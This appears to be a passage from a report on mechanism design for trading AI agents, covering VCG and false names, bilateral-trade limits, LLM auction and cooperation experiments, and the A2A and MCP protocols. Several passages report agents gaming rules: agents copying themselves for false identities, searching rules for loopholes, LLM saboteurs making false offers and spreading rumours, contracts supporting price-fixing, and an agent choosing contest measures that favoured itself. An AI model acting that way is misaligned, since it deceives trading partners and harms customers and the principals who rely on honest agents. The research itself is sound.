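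*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) cites a proof by Yokoo and colleagues that no mechanism can be both immune to false names and efficient. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, an immune auction of *m* items may achieve no more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is 20% for nine items.

This is a worst case, and VCG itself may do better. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) proves that VCG with bids in fixed steps stays efficient even when bidders use false names, but only if all bidders follow a particular kind of strategy.

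An AI agent may be able to gain a second identity just by copying itself, while a person may need a second account or company. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat multiple identities as a basic threat to open agent networks, and add that an agent's code can change while its name stays the same. VCG therefore depends on an identity system that ties every agent to a responsible principal.

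### Why one buyer and one seller cannot always trade efficiently

VCG has a further problem when both sides of a trade hold private information, even if neither colludes or uses a false name. Suppose a buyer values an item at *v* and the seller's cost is *c*, with both numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Under an efficient mechanism, they trade whenever *v* exceeds *c*, which happens half the time. The average gain from trade is 1/6, counting cases without a trade as zero.

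Under VCG, the buyer pays *c* and the seller receives *v*. If *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.8, and each gains 0.3. But the sale creates only 0.3 in total, so someone else has to provide the other 0.3. The deficit always equals the gain from the trade, so the average subsidy is also 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer's and a seller's values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, no trading mechanism is efficient, individually rational and Bayesian incentive-compatible without an outside subsidy. By the revelation principle, the result also applies to free-form negotiation between agents that play an equilibrium.

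This is because the mechanism must make telling the truth at least as profitable as lying. A buyer whose value is slightly above *v* can pretend that its value is exactly *v*. It then gets the same deals on the same terms as a buyer with value *v*, and each deal is worth slightly more to it. It must gain at least as much by telling the truth, so a buyer's expected gain must rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of trading.

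In an efficient mechanism, a buyer with value *v* trades whenever the cost is below *v*, which has probability *v*. The buyer's expected gain rises with *v* at a rate equal to this probability, so it is at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers gain at least 1/6 on average. The two sides together must therefore receive at least 1/3, but their trades create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider has to supply the difference.

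The theorem does not apply to every deal. If everyone knows that the servers are always worth more than $18,000 to the buyer and cost the supplier less, a fixed price of $18,000 is efficient and neither side has a reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, where a fixed price of 2 is also fully efficient. Full efficiency is impossible when the two sides are unsure whether a deal is worth making and their values can fall anywhere within a continuous range.

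### Which property to give up

Ghoroghi concludes that the practical question is which property to relax and what is lost by doing so. One option is to relax individual rationality. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with mechanisms that are efficient and need no subsidy, but some traders expect to lose under them. A firm could impose such a mechanism on divisions that trade with each other, since it can order them to take part.

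A marketplace of independent companies cannot give that order, but it can charge for membership in advance. In the example with values between 0 and 1, VCG gives each side an average gain of 1/6. If each side paid a fee of 1/12 before learning its value, the two fees would cover the average subsidy, and each side would still expect to gain 1/12. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to traders who already know their values when they decide whether to take part. Advance fees work only if companies commit to the marketplace before they know what they will want from it.

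The other option is to give up some efficiency. In a split-the-difference double auction, the buyer and the seller simultaneously name a price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they do not trade. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this example, neither side names its true value. A buyer with value *v* offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12, and a seller with cost *c* asks (2/3)*c* + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 therefore offers about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 asks about 0.58, so they miss a trade that would have created a gain of 0.1.

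Under these two formulas, the buyer and seller trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. This rules out almost 44% of the worthwhile trades, but only the least valuable ones, so the average gain is still 9/64, or 84% of the maximum. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism with voluntary participation and no subsidy can do better in this example. However, the same auction also has worse equilibria. In one, the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always offers 0, so they never trade, and neither can gain by changing its price alone.

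Other rules for the same buyer and seller recover different amounts:

| Rule | When they trade | Average gain | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG with a subsidy | *v* exceeds *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Split the difference | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *v* is above 1/2 and *c* is below | 1/8 | 75% |
| A random side makes a final offer | The other side accepts | 1/8 | 75% |
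| A broker maximises its own profit | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

Myerson and Satterthwaite also derive the rule that earns a broker the most when it controls the only route to a trade. Under this rule, the broker blocks many worthwhile deals and keeps half of the gains from the rest. Companies that trade through a platform's agents therefore need to know what the platform is trying to maximise.

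### How much second-best rules can recover

The shares in the table depend on how values are distributed, and a designer may face a less convenient case. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best feasible mechanism achieves at least half of the gains from full efficiency, whatever the distributions, as long as the two values are independent. Some distributions bring the share arbitrarily close to one half, so no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had established only that the guarantee lay between about 32% and 74%.

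A designer has to know the distributions to find that best mechanism. The designer doesn't need to know them to let a randomly chosen side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, although whoever makes the offer needs some idea of what the other will accept. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline, 2025) gives a geometric proof that this rule always secures at least a quarter of the maximum. Liu and colleagues report that later work has raised the guarantee to 1/*e*, about 37%. *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) proves the same guarantee for matching markets, in which many buyers and sellers pair off.

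These guarantees assume only Bayesian honesty, meaning that honesty is optimal given a trader's beliefs about the other side. Dominant-strategy mechanisms make honesty optimal regardless of beliefs, but they may recover almost none of the gains from trade in unfavourable cases. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) proves that no such mechanism can guarantee a fixed fraction of those gains, even if the operator may withhold part of the buyer's payment from the seller.

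The result looks less bleak in terms of total welfare, which includes the item's value to a seller who keeps it. If an item is worth 100 to the seller and 101 to the buyer, failing to trade loses all the gains from trade but only about 1% of the welfare. A well-chosen fixed price guarantees about 74% of the maximum welfare.

Larger markets also make the problem easier. One method, called trade reduction, ranks the worthwhile trades and cancels the least valuable. The remaining buyers pay the cancelled buyer's value, and the remaining sellers receive the cancelled seller's cost. No one who trades can influence their own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy, and the operator never runs a deficit. The market loses at most 2% of the gains when there are 50 worthwhile trades, but with one buyer and one seller, the method cancels the only trade. This gives companies a reason to prefer a busy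 exchange to a private negotiation.

### Do AI agents fit the assumptions?

All these results assume that each agent knows what an outcome is worth to its principal and that this value does not change while the mechanism is running. A buyer that cuts its spending limit during a negotiation breaks the second assumption. The first assumption may fail more often. Zhang and colleagues point out that people give agents many of their goals as natural-language rules, which may not translate fully into numbers. They also expect agents that reason well to search the rules for loopholes, including moves the designer never modelled.

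Bayesian mechanisms also assume that everyone shares the same beliefs about how values are distributed. Ghoroghi gives the example of companies that are negotiating a building renovation meant to last 25 years and cannot agree on probabilities for future energy prices. A mechanism that makes honesty optimal under one set of beliefs may not do so under another. VCG avoids this problem because it does not depend on beliefs, but it runs a deficit in a trade between two parties.

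The theory also treats money as a common measure that agents can spend freely. Suppose the agent that values the computing slot at 10 has authority to spend only 5. It bids 5 and loses to the agent that values the slot at 7, so the slot goes to the wrong agent even though nobody has lied. Agents inside one firm may have no money to exchange. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that with three or more options and no limits on preferences, no reasonable rule makes honesty optimal for everyone unless one participant dictates the result.

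In some restricted problems, rules can remove the incentive to lie without using payments. One such rule is deferred acceptance, which many school systems use to assign places. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest. Rejected students apply to their next choice until the rejections stop. A rejection never harms a student's chances at the next school, so students have no reason to misstate their ranking. The same procedure could assign AI agents to tasks or machines.

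Even when a mechanism makes honesty the best strategy for a principal, the principal's agent may not follow it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had language models bid in second-price auctions for items worth between $0 and $49. Four older models bid too low on average, by $0.50 to $5.30. Their written plans often included bidding just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

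The same models' average underbid shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20 in an ascending auction, where the price rises and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. In theory both formats give the item to the same bidder at the same price, but the ascending auction makes the safe choice easier to see. A short explanation that a bid determines whether a bidder wins, but not what it pays, also helped. Models bid worse when asked to think about their rivals' bids.

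Even without this help, bids from more capable models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) differed from their true values by an average of only 3 cents. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had mistaken the auction for another kind and correctly derived the best strategy for that kind. The rewording did not affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

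An operator that checks only who won an auction can miss errors like these until the competition becomes closer. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a VCG auction 30 times with each of two Llama models, and the item went to the right bidder every time. One model's winning agent always bid its exact value of 90, but the other's did so only once and otherwise bid anywhere from 75 to 100. In one of their examples, the next-highest value is 65, so a bid of 75 still wins, but it would lose to a rival that bid its value of 80.

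Such mistakes also weaken the revelation principle, which assumes that agents play an equilibrium. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studied traders who think only a limited number of steps ahead, and found that a designer who considers only mechanisms in which traders report truthfully may overlook better ones. A designer therefore has to test a mechanism's actual format and wording with the language models that will use it, and test again when a company replaces its model.

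## Which cooperation mechanisms work when language models play?

A cooperation mechanism adds something to the original game, such as further rounds, a record of past conduct, a mediator or a contract. Agents can still do everything they could do before, and no outside money comes in. Auctions and trading rules, by contrast, replace open bargaining with a new procedure. Game theorists have long known that each of the four additions can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) traces them to works published between 1960 and 2010. The theory doesn't establish whether language models cooperate under these mechanisms, and researchers first compared all four using language models in 2026.

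### Four additions to the server purchase

In the server purchase, two candid agents gain $2,000 each, and two agents that misstate gain $1,000 each. If only one misstates, it gains $3,000 and its partner gains nothing.

Repetition can keep agents candid because misstating now loses them future gains. Suppose that after every deal there is a probability *p* that the two companies will trade again. Each agent is candid until the other misstates, and from then on it always misstates. An agent that stays candid expects a total of 2/(1 − *p*). One that misstates gets 3 now and 1 in each later deal, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Candour does at least as well when *p* is 1/2 or more. At *p* = 0.8, it earns 10 and misstating earns 7. If the agents knew which deal would be the last, neither would have a reason to be candid in it. Both would then misstate in the deal before it too, and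 so on back to the first.

Reputation extends the threat of retaliation to agents that change partners after every deal. A supplier that misstates to one buyer gains 1 today, but later buyers can read its record and misstate in return. The record is hard to interpret, however, because a supplier that misstated last week may have cheated an honest buyer or punished a known cheat. To tell the difference, the next buyer also has to see the earlier buyer's record and the records of that buyer's partners.

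A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, under rules that everyone knows beforehand. Suppose the mediator is candid for both agents if both delegate, but misstates for an agent that delegates alone. The buyer then gains:

| | Supplier's agent delegates | Supplier's agent is candid | Supplier's agent misstates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
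| **Buyer's agent is candid** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Buyer's agent misstates** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating does at least as well as the alternatives in every column, so the buyer takes no risk by delegating. A mediator that was candid even when only one side delegated would be useless, because the other side could exploit delegation as easily as candour.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. If an agent that misstates to a candid partner must pay that partner more than 1, candour becomes the dominant strategy. A payment of 1.5 deters an agent from misstating to a candid partner, as the marketplace's $1,500 fine would. Unlike the fine, the payment goes to the candid partner, which ends with 1.5 instead of the 1 it would have earned by misstating too. Signing the contract raises each company's expected gain from 1 to 2.

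### How CoopEval compares them

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models under all four mechanisms. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the server purchase. They added three other social dilemmas:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers that charge 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by charging 4, and this reasoning leads both down to 2.
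- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a common pot. The pot grows by half and all three get an equal share, so each point returns only half a point to the player who contributed it. Players end with 1.5 points each if all contribute and 1 each if nobody does.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, while a trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. Both earn 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. A trustee that keeps the proceeds of the larger investment earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

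The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts stated all the payoffs and told each agent to maximise its own total points. They labelled the moves neutrally so that an agent could not recognise a famous game by name. Each model made more than 8,500 decisions, against every combination of opponents.

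Under the repetition and reputation mechanisms, agents had an 80% chance of playing another round and saw the last three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues tried two kinds of reputation record. The simple record listed a partner's past games, while the full record also included the histories of the agents the partner had played.

The agents wrote the terms for mediation and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and then all agents voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw settled ties. A winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it, while each agent could choose whether to delegate to a winning mediator.

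Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all four families of mechanism can support cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome, such as mutual candour, to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then each mechanism has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. In the proof, all players do their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, they all return to the original equilibrium. This threat is credible because carrying it out is in each player's interest once someone has deviated.

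For reputation, the proof that threats are credible requires the full record. With the simple record, or with a memory of a few rounds as in the experiment, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that players would not want to carry out. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that language models will achieve it.

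### Contracts and mediation did best

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn when all defect and 1 is what they earn when all cooperate. The table applies this scale to each game:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
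| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, full record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in most games.

The averages combine results that differ widely between games. Repetition did almost as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and better in the trust game. Much of the lead for contracts comes from the public goods game, where a player can punish a free rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. The averages also have wide margins of error, 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation, so the order of those two is uncertain.

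Contracts work well in groups of mixed ability because one good proposal is often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Once the agents had signed such a contract, even a weak model could identify the better move. A mediator helps only if the agents delegate to it, and GPT-4o and Qwen often did not. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

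Some models gained more from contracts than others. Contracts move points between players, so an agent can earn more than 1, and both versions of Gemini averaged more than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

Cooperation among the players can also harm outsiders. In the traveller's dilemma, the players are sellers and the "cooperative" outcome is the highest price, so a contract that achieves it is a price-fixing agreement against their customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion, so a marketplace that enforces agents' contracts would also need to check what they are for.

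### Why selection for high scores raises cooperation

Companies will tend to replace agents that earn little. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that scored above average. The models themselves did not learn.

Without a mechanism, the most cooperative model, GPT-4o, earned the least because the others exploited it. As selection reduced its share, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

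Mechanisms reversed this effect by making cooperation profitable. Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged about 0.86. As GPT-4o's share shrank, the remaining agents more often met partners that also delegated, and delegating became even more profitable. Average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts.

A model's early score can be a poor guide to its later performance. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest score in the original mix but the second-lowest after selection. A company that tests an agent against today's opponents may therefore choose one that does badly once the opponents change.

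Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for the reputation mechanism, because the simulation requires a score for each pairing of models. Under reputation, an agent's result also depends on whom its partners have met before.

### Why more reputation data did not help

Agents averaged 0.23 with the full record and 0.32 with the simple one. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the extra data did not help than that it did harm. In theory, the full record should support cooperation better, because it lets agents distinguish a cheat from an agent that punished one.

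Language models may handle long histories badly. The full record is a nested list that shows each past game along with the earlier games of the agents involved. When Tewolde and colleagues cut the visible history in the prisoner's dilemma from three rounds to two, the score with the full record rose from 0.36 to 0.54. With four rounds it was 0.41, so a longer history did not always lower the score. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of seven models in repeated games of up to 500 rounds, also links longer recall to weaker cooperation.

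Poor reading cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the stag hunt, where an agent gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner, the same models averaged at least 4.89 out of 5 with either kind of record, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism.

The models' responses to cooperation and defection suggest another cause. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Most models defected in at least half of their first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Records of defection therefore built up quickly, and a fuller history gave agents more defections to react to.

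The models also did not seem to weigh future losses as the theory assumes. A greater chance of another round should make cooperation more attractive, but with the simple record, the prisoner's dilemma score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as that chance rose from 70% to 90%.

### Reputation works better when agents can choose partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini meet in pairs. After each meeting, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay connected. It can also gossip about the partner to other agents.

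Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. They also removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds:

| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
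| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive and so gave few warnings about cheats.

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the rescaled score equals the share of cooperative choices. Agents cooperated about 41% of the time with the simple record and 36% with the full one, far below the 93% in RepuNet. The instructions may explain part of the gap, since some RepuNet agents started with a preference for the group's welfare, whereas every CoopEval agent was told to maximise its own points.

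RepuNet's agents could also avoid known cheats, while CoopEval assigned partners at random. In the server purchase, an agent that nobody will deal with earns 0 in later rounds instead of 1, so honesty is worthwhile once the chance of another deal reaches 1/3 rather than 1/2. An honest agent that refuses a deal also avoids adding a misstatement to its record.

A marketplace experiment supports this explanation. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3 bartered perishable goods for 200 rounds. Each agent produced one of three goods but could benefit only from the other two, and either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added saboteurs that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The agents could always talk to each other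 and remember past partners.

| Addition to conversation and memory | Total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Reputation scores and choice of partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator with automatic penalties | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that charges for complaints | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 685 |

Public reputation scores alone left honest agents 9% worse off than no added mechanism. When agents could also drop partners and look for new ones, they ended up 12% better off. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

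### Contracts can cost more than they save

Contracts worked best of the mechanisms in CoopEval, but in Ng and Shen's market they did worse than no added mechanism. A CoopEval contract covers a whole game, and each agent signs it once. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each trade. They rejected or ignored 1,448 of 4,817 contracts and breached 21% of those that came due. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with no added mechanism. Without contracts, agents that would have dealt honestly anyway avoided the extra steps.

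Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. Mediation required one action and no fee, and if both sides delegated to the mediator, neither could cheat. Agents that could pay to punish a cheat tended to let others pay instead, and the court's fee discouraged complaints.

Ng and Shen then tried to defeat mediation with saboteurs that were themselves language models. The most effective of six attack prompts reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%. Saboteurs given this prompt made tempting offers that they did not intend to honour, and they spread rumours based on real trades. For example, they would mention a genuine trade that other agents could verify, then add an unverifiable claim that the partner was saving its best prices for someone else.

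Contracts may be worth the trouble when one side has to help first and wait for its reward. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using two agents that cross a board of coloured squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so an agent may need to spend a chip on its partner's move now in return for help later. The agents could negotiate a contract before they started, and software then enforced it. Wyse and colleagues found that these contracts can produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

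### Do agents report honestly to a matching mechanism?

With contracts and mediators, agents have to work out good terms themselves. A matching mechanism, such as deferred acceptance, fixes the procedure, and each agent only submits a ranking. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five such mechanisms with free negotiation. Five agents sought partners among five others, as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's true preferences, which makes it easier to find lies that would benefit the agent telling them.

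Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of runs in every setting. A result is stable if no agent would rather be unmatched and no two agents would both prefer each other to the partners they got. When the agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, at most 60% of runs in any setting were stable. Results were better when one side could choose whom to approach. In a few settings almost every run was then stable, but the rate was usually below 70%.

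Hoshino and colleagues also measured how often agents submitted their true rankings, and compared the results with earlier experiments on people:

| Mechanism | Is honesty always a best strategy? | Honest LLM agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Agents choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

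The efficiency-adjusted version gives up some stability to get better matches for the proposing side, and participants can sometimes get a better match by lying about their preferences. The figures for people choosing in random order come from experiments with different instructions, so the comparison with them is only approximate.

Agents did lie when lying clearly benefited them. Under the Boston mechanism, each round's matches are final, so an agent that ranks a popular partner first and is rejected may find its second choice already taken. Many agents misreported their rankings to avoid this, and often got a better partner. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, lies often backfired.

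Agents were also less reliably honest under top trading cycles, a more complicated procedure in which they in effect swap priorities with each other. Telling the truth is always a best strategy there, but Gemini's agents did so only 70% to 90% of the time in most cases. Agents were about 4 percentage points less honest when the market was described as a job market than when a formally identical one was described as a school market.

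Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompts mentioned neither. Their honesty may therefore come partly from textbook descriptions in the training data, and agents may do worse under a mechanism that no textbook covers. In auction experiments by Zhu and colleagues, an unfamiliar description of the rules led Claude Sonnet 5 to bid badly, which fits this explanation.

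### Known payoffs and guaranteed enforcement

CoopEval's agents have full information about what every outcome is worth to every player. A buyer and a supplier usually lack this information, and agents that write a contract without it may set the payment too low to deter lying. The limits on efficient trade that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved also apply when information is private.

The experiments also assume enforcement. In CoopEval, software records each move and transfers the points a contract requires. In the server purchase, someone would have to establish that an agent had misstated its principal's needs and then make the company pay. The mediators in CoopEval and in Ng and Shen's market always follow their published rules and charge nothing. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of mechanisms mostly ignore such costs.

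CoopEval's games have only two or three players, and newer models have superseded all six that it tested. No one seems to have repeated the full comparison with those newer models. Neither Ng and Shen nor Wyse and colleagues used newer models, and in November 2026 *Guardrails Between Agents* still cited CoopEval for the comparison of the four mechanisms.

Stronger models might raise the scores for mediation and contracts, since the weakest models caused much of the shortfall, but they might also be better at writing terms that favour themselves. CoopEval limits this risk by requiring a contract to attach the same payment to a given move, whichever player makes it. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents had more freedom. They settled a dispute with a performance contest, and the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

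## What do today's agent protocols standardise, and who sets them?

In laboratory games, one program passes every message between the agents and keeps the record, but two companies that trade have no such shared program. Their agents may come from different vendors and run on different clouds, so they need a shared format to read each other's offers. An order for servers would use the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) between the two companies and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) inside each one.

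### One order under A2A 1.0

The supplier first publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its agent, at a fixed address on its website. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the card's main contents: the names of the agent and the company behind it, the skills on offer (here, quoting for servers), the web addresses that accept requests, and the ways a client can prove its identity. The buyer's agent fetches the card and checks the addresses in the supplier's order of preference until it finds one whose format it supports. Anyone can read this card, but the supplier can keep a fuller version for clients that have logged in.

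Next, the buyer's agent authenticates, perhaps with an API key (a secret string the supplier issued) or an OAuth 2.0 token (a temporary pass from a login service). The protocol covers how an agent presents a credential, while the companies decide who gets one. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), Kevin Paige, security chief at the software company C1.ai, compares MCP and A2A to a dial tone, because neither settles who has the right to make the call.

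The buyer's agent then sends a message asking for a price. The supplier's agent can answer at once, or it can open a task, a job with its own identifier that passes through defined states:

| State | What it could mean in the server order |
|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The supplier's agent has received the request |
| WORKING | It is checking stock and preparing an offer |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | It needs an answer, such as a delivery date or a reply to its price |
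| AUTH_REQUIRED | It needs another credential before it can go on |
| COMPLETED | It has finished and returned the order confirmation |
| FAILED | It could not finish the job |
| CANCELED | The buyer withdrew the request |
| REJECTED | The supplier declined the job |

The agents bargain while the task is paused in the INPUT_REQUIRED state. A2A has no message type for an offer or counter-offer. A message has a role (user or agent) and one or more parts that hold text, a file or structured data, so the companies choose how to write a price.

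The states do matter if the buyer changes its mind. If the buyer lowers its spending limit while the task is still WORKING, its agent can ask to cancel the task. Once the task is COMPLETED, a cancellation request or a new message to that task returns an error. The buyer's agent can open another task under the same conversation identifier to ask for a refund, but the protocol doesn't oblige the supplier to agree.

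The result arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for whatever a task produces, such as a document or a data file. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) compares three ways for the buyer's agent to follow the work until then. The agent can request the task's status repeatedly, which works even behind a strict firewall but wastes requests. If the supplier needs 20 minutes and the buyer's agent checks every 30 seconds, it sends 40 requests to detect perhaps four changes. The agent can also hold a connection open and receive each change as it happens, or register a web address to which the supplier's agent sends updates. With a registered address, the buyer's system must check that each update concerns a task it created, and it should be prepared for duplicates.

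### Tools behind each agent

To handle the order, the buyer's agent uses MCP to look up its budget, and the supplier's agent uses it to look up its stock. The application around a language model requests a list of the operations a remote system offers, calls one of them and receives a structured answer (Rijo, *Explaining MCP*, 2026). Google's *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols* divides the work the same way in its example of a restaurant kitchen. The kitchen's agent checks its own inventory through MCP, but it has to use A2A to get wholesale prices and delivery windows, which only other companies' agents have.

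The supplier could also offer its price list as an MCP tool instead of running its own agent, which would suit a fixed price. With A2A, the buyer's agent deals with another agent that can ask questions, refuse or bargain. In The Information's *Panel Recap*, Google's Rao Surapaneni says MCP works well for a developer or department with full access to the data and tools, while A2A is for work that crosses such boundaries.

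MCP also restricts each access token to one server, which may not pass it on to another, CBINEWS reports. A stock database that receives a token from the buyer's agent therefore cannot use it to access the buyer's accounts.

### What agents may keep to themselves

A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The buyer's agent sees the card, the task and its states, and whatever the supplier's agent returns, but not that agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Under this principle, which Google's 2025 specification calls "Opaque Execution", agents collaborate "based on declared capabilities and exchanged information".

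Companies with conflicting interests could hardly accept a protocol that exposed their agents' internal workings. If the supplier's agent had to reveal its memory, the buyer could see that the servers cost the supplier $16,000 and offer a dollar more. Opacity also protects trade secrets and lets the supplier replace its model without telling its customers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* presents opacity as a benefit, since organisations can connect specialised agents without sharing internal implementations or relying on one vendor.

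The principle does not forbid disclosure, and two companies could agree to exchange more. But under A2A alone, an invented quote of $16,500 from a rival looks the same as a genuine one. Anyone who wants to know how an agent produced a message has to get the records from the company that runs it.

### Earlier languages tried to standardise meaning

Researchers in the 1990s wanted agents to share a way of marking each message's purpose, as well as a format. *What Is Agent to Agent Communication* traces the first widely known attempt, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), to a project of the US military research agency DARPA. Each KQML message carried a "performative", a label for what the sender was doing, such as asking, telling or replying. The idea came from speech-act theory, which treats utterances as actions. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), formed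 in 1996, then standardised a language with performatives such as inform, request and propose.

FIPA defined these performatives partly by the sender's state of mind. To inform another agent of something, an agent must believe it and intend the other agent to believe it too. By this definition, a buyer's agent that "informs" the supplier of an invented quote misuses the language.

The supplier, however, cannot find out, because it sees only the label and the content, which would be identical if the quote were real. Reading the buyer's software might not settle the matter either, because someone would first have to decide which part of the program counts as a belief. A company therefore cannot test whether another company's agent complies with a rule about sincerity, which matters most when the agent has something to gain by lying.

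An alternative is to define a message by the public commitment it creates. A proposal to sell at $18,000 would bind the supplier to that price if the buyer accepted in time. An observer with the messages and the invoice could check whether the supplier honoured that price without knowing what the supplier's agent believed.

A2A uses neither approach, since its messages carry no performatives. It standardises how agents report a job's progress, but COMPLETED means only that the supplier's agent has declared the job finished.

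### Finding, paying and carrying the traffic

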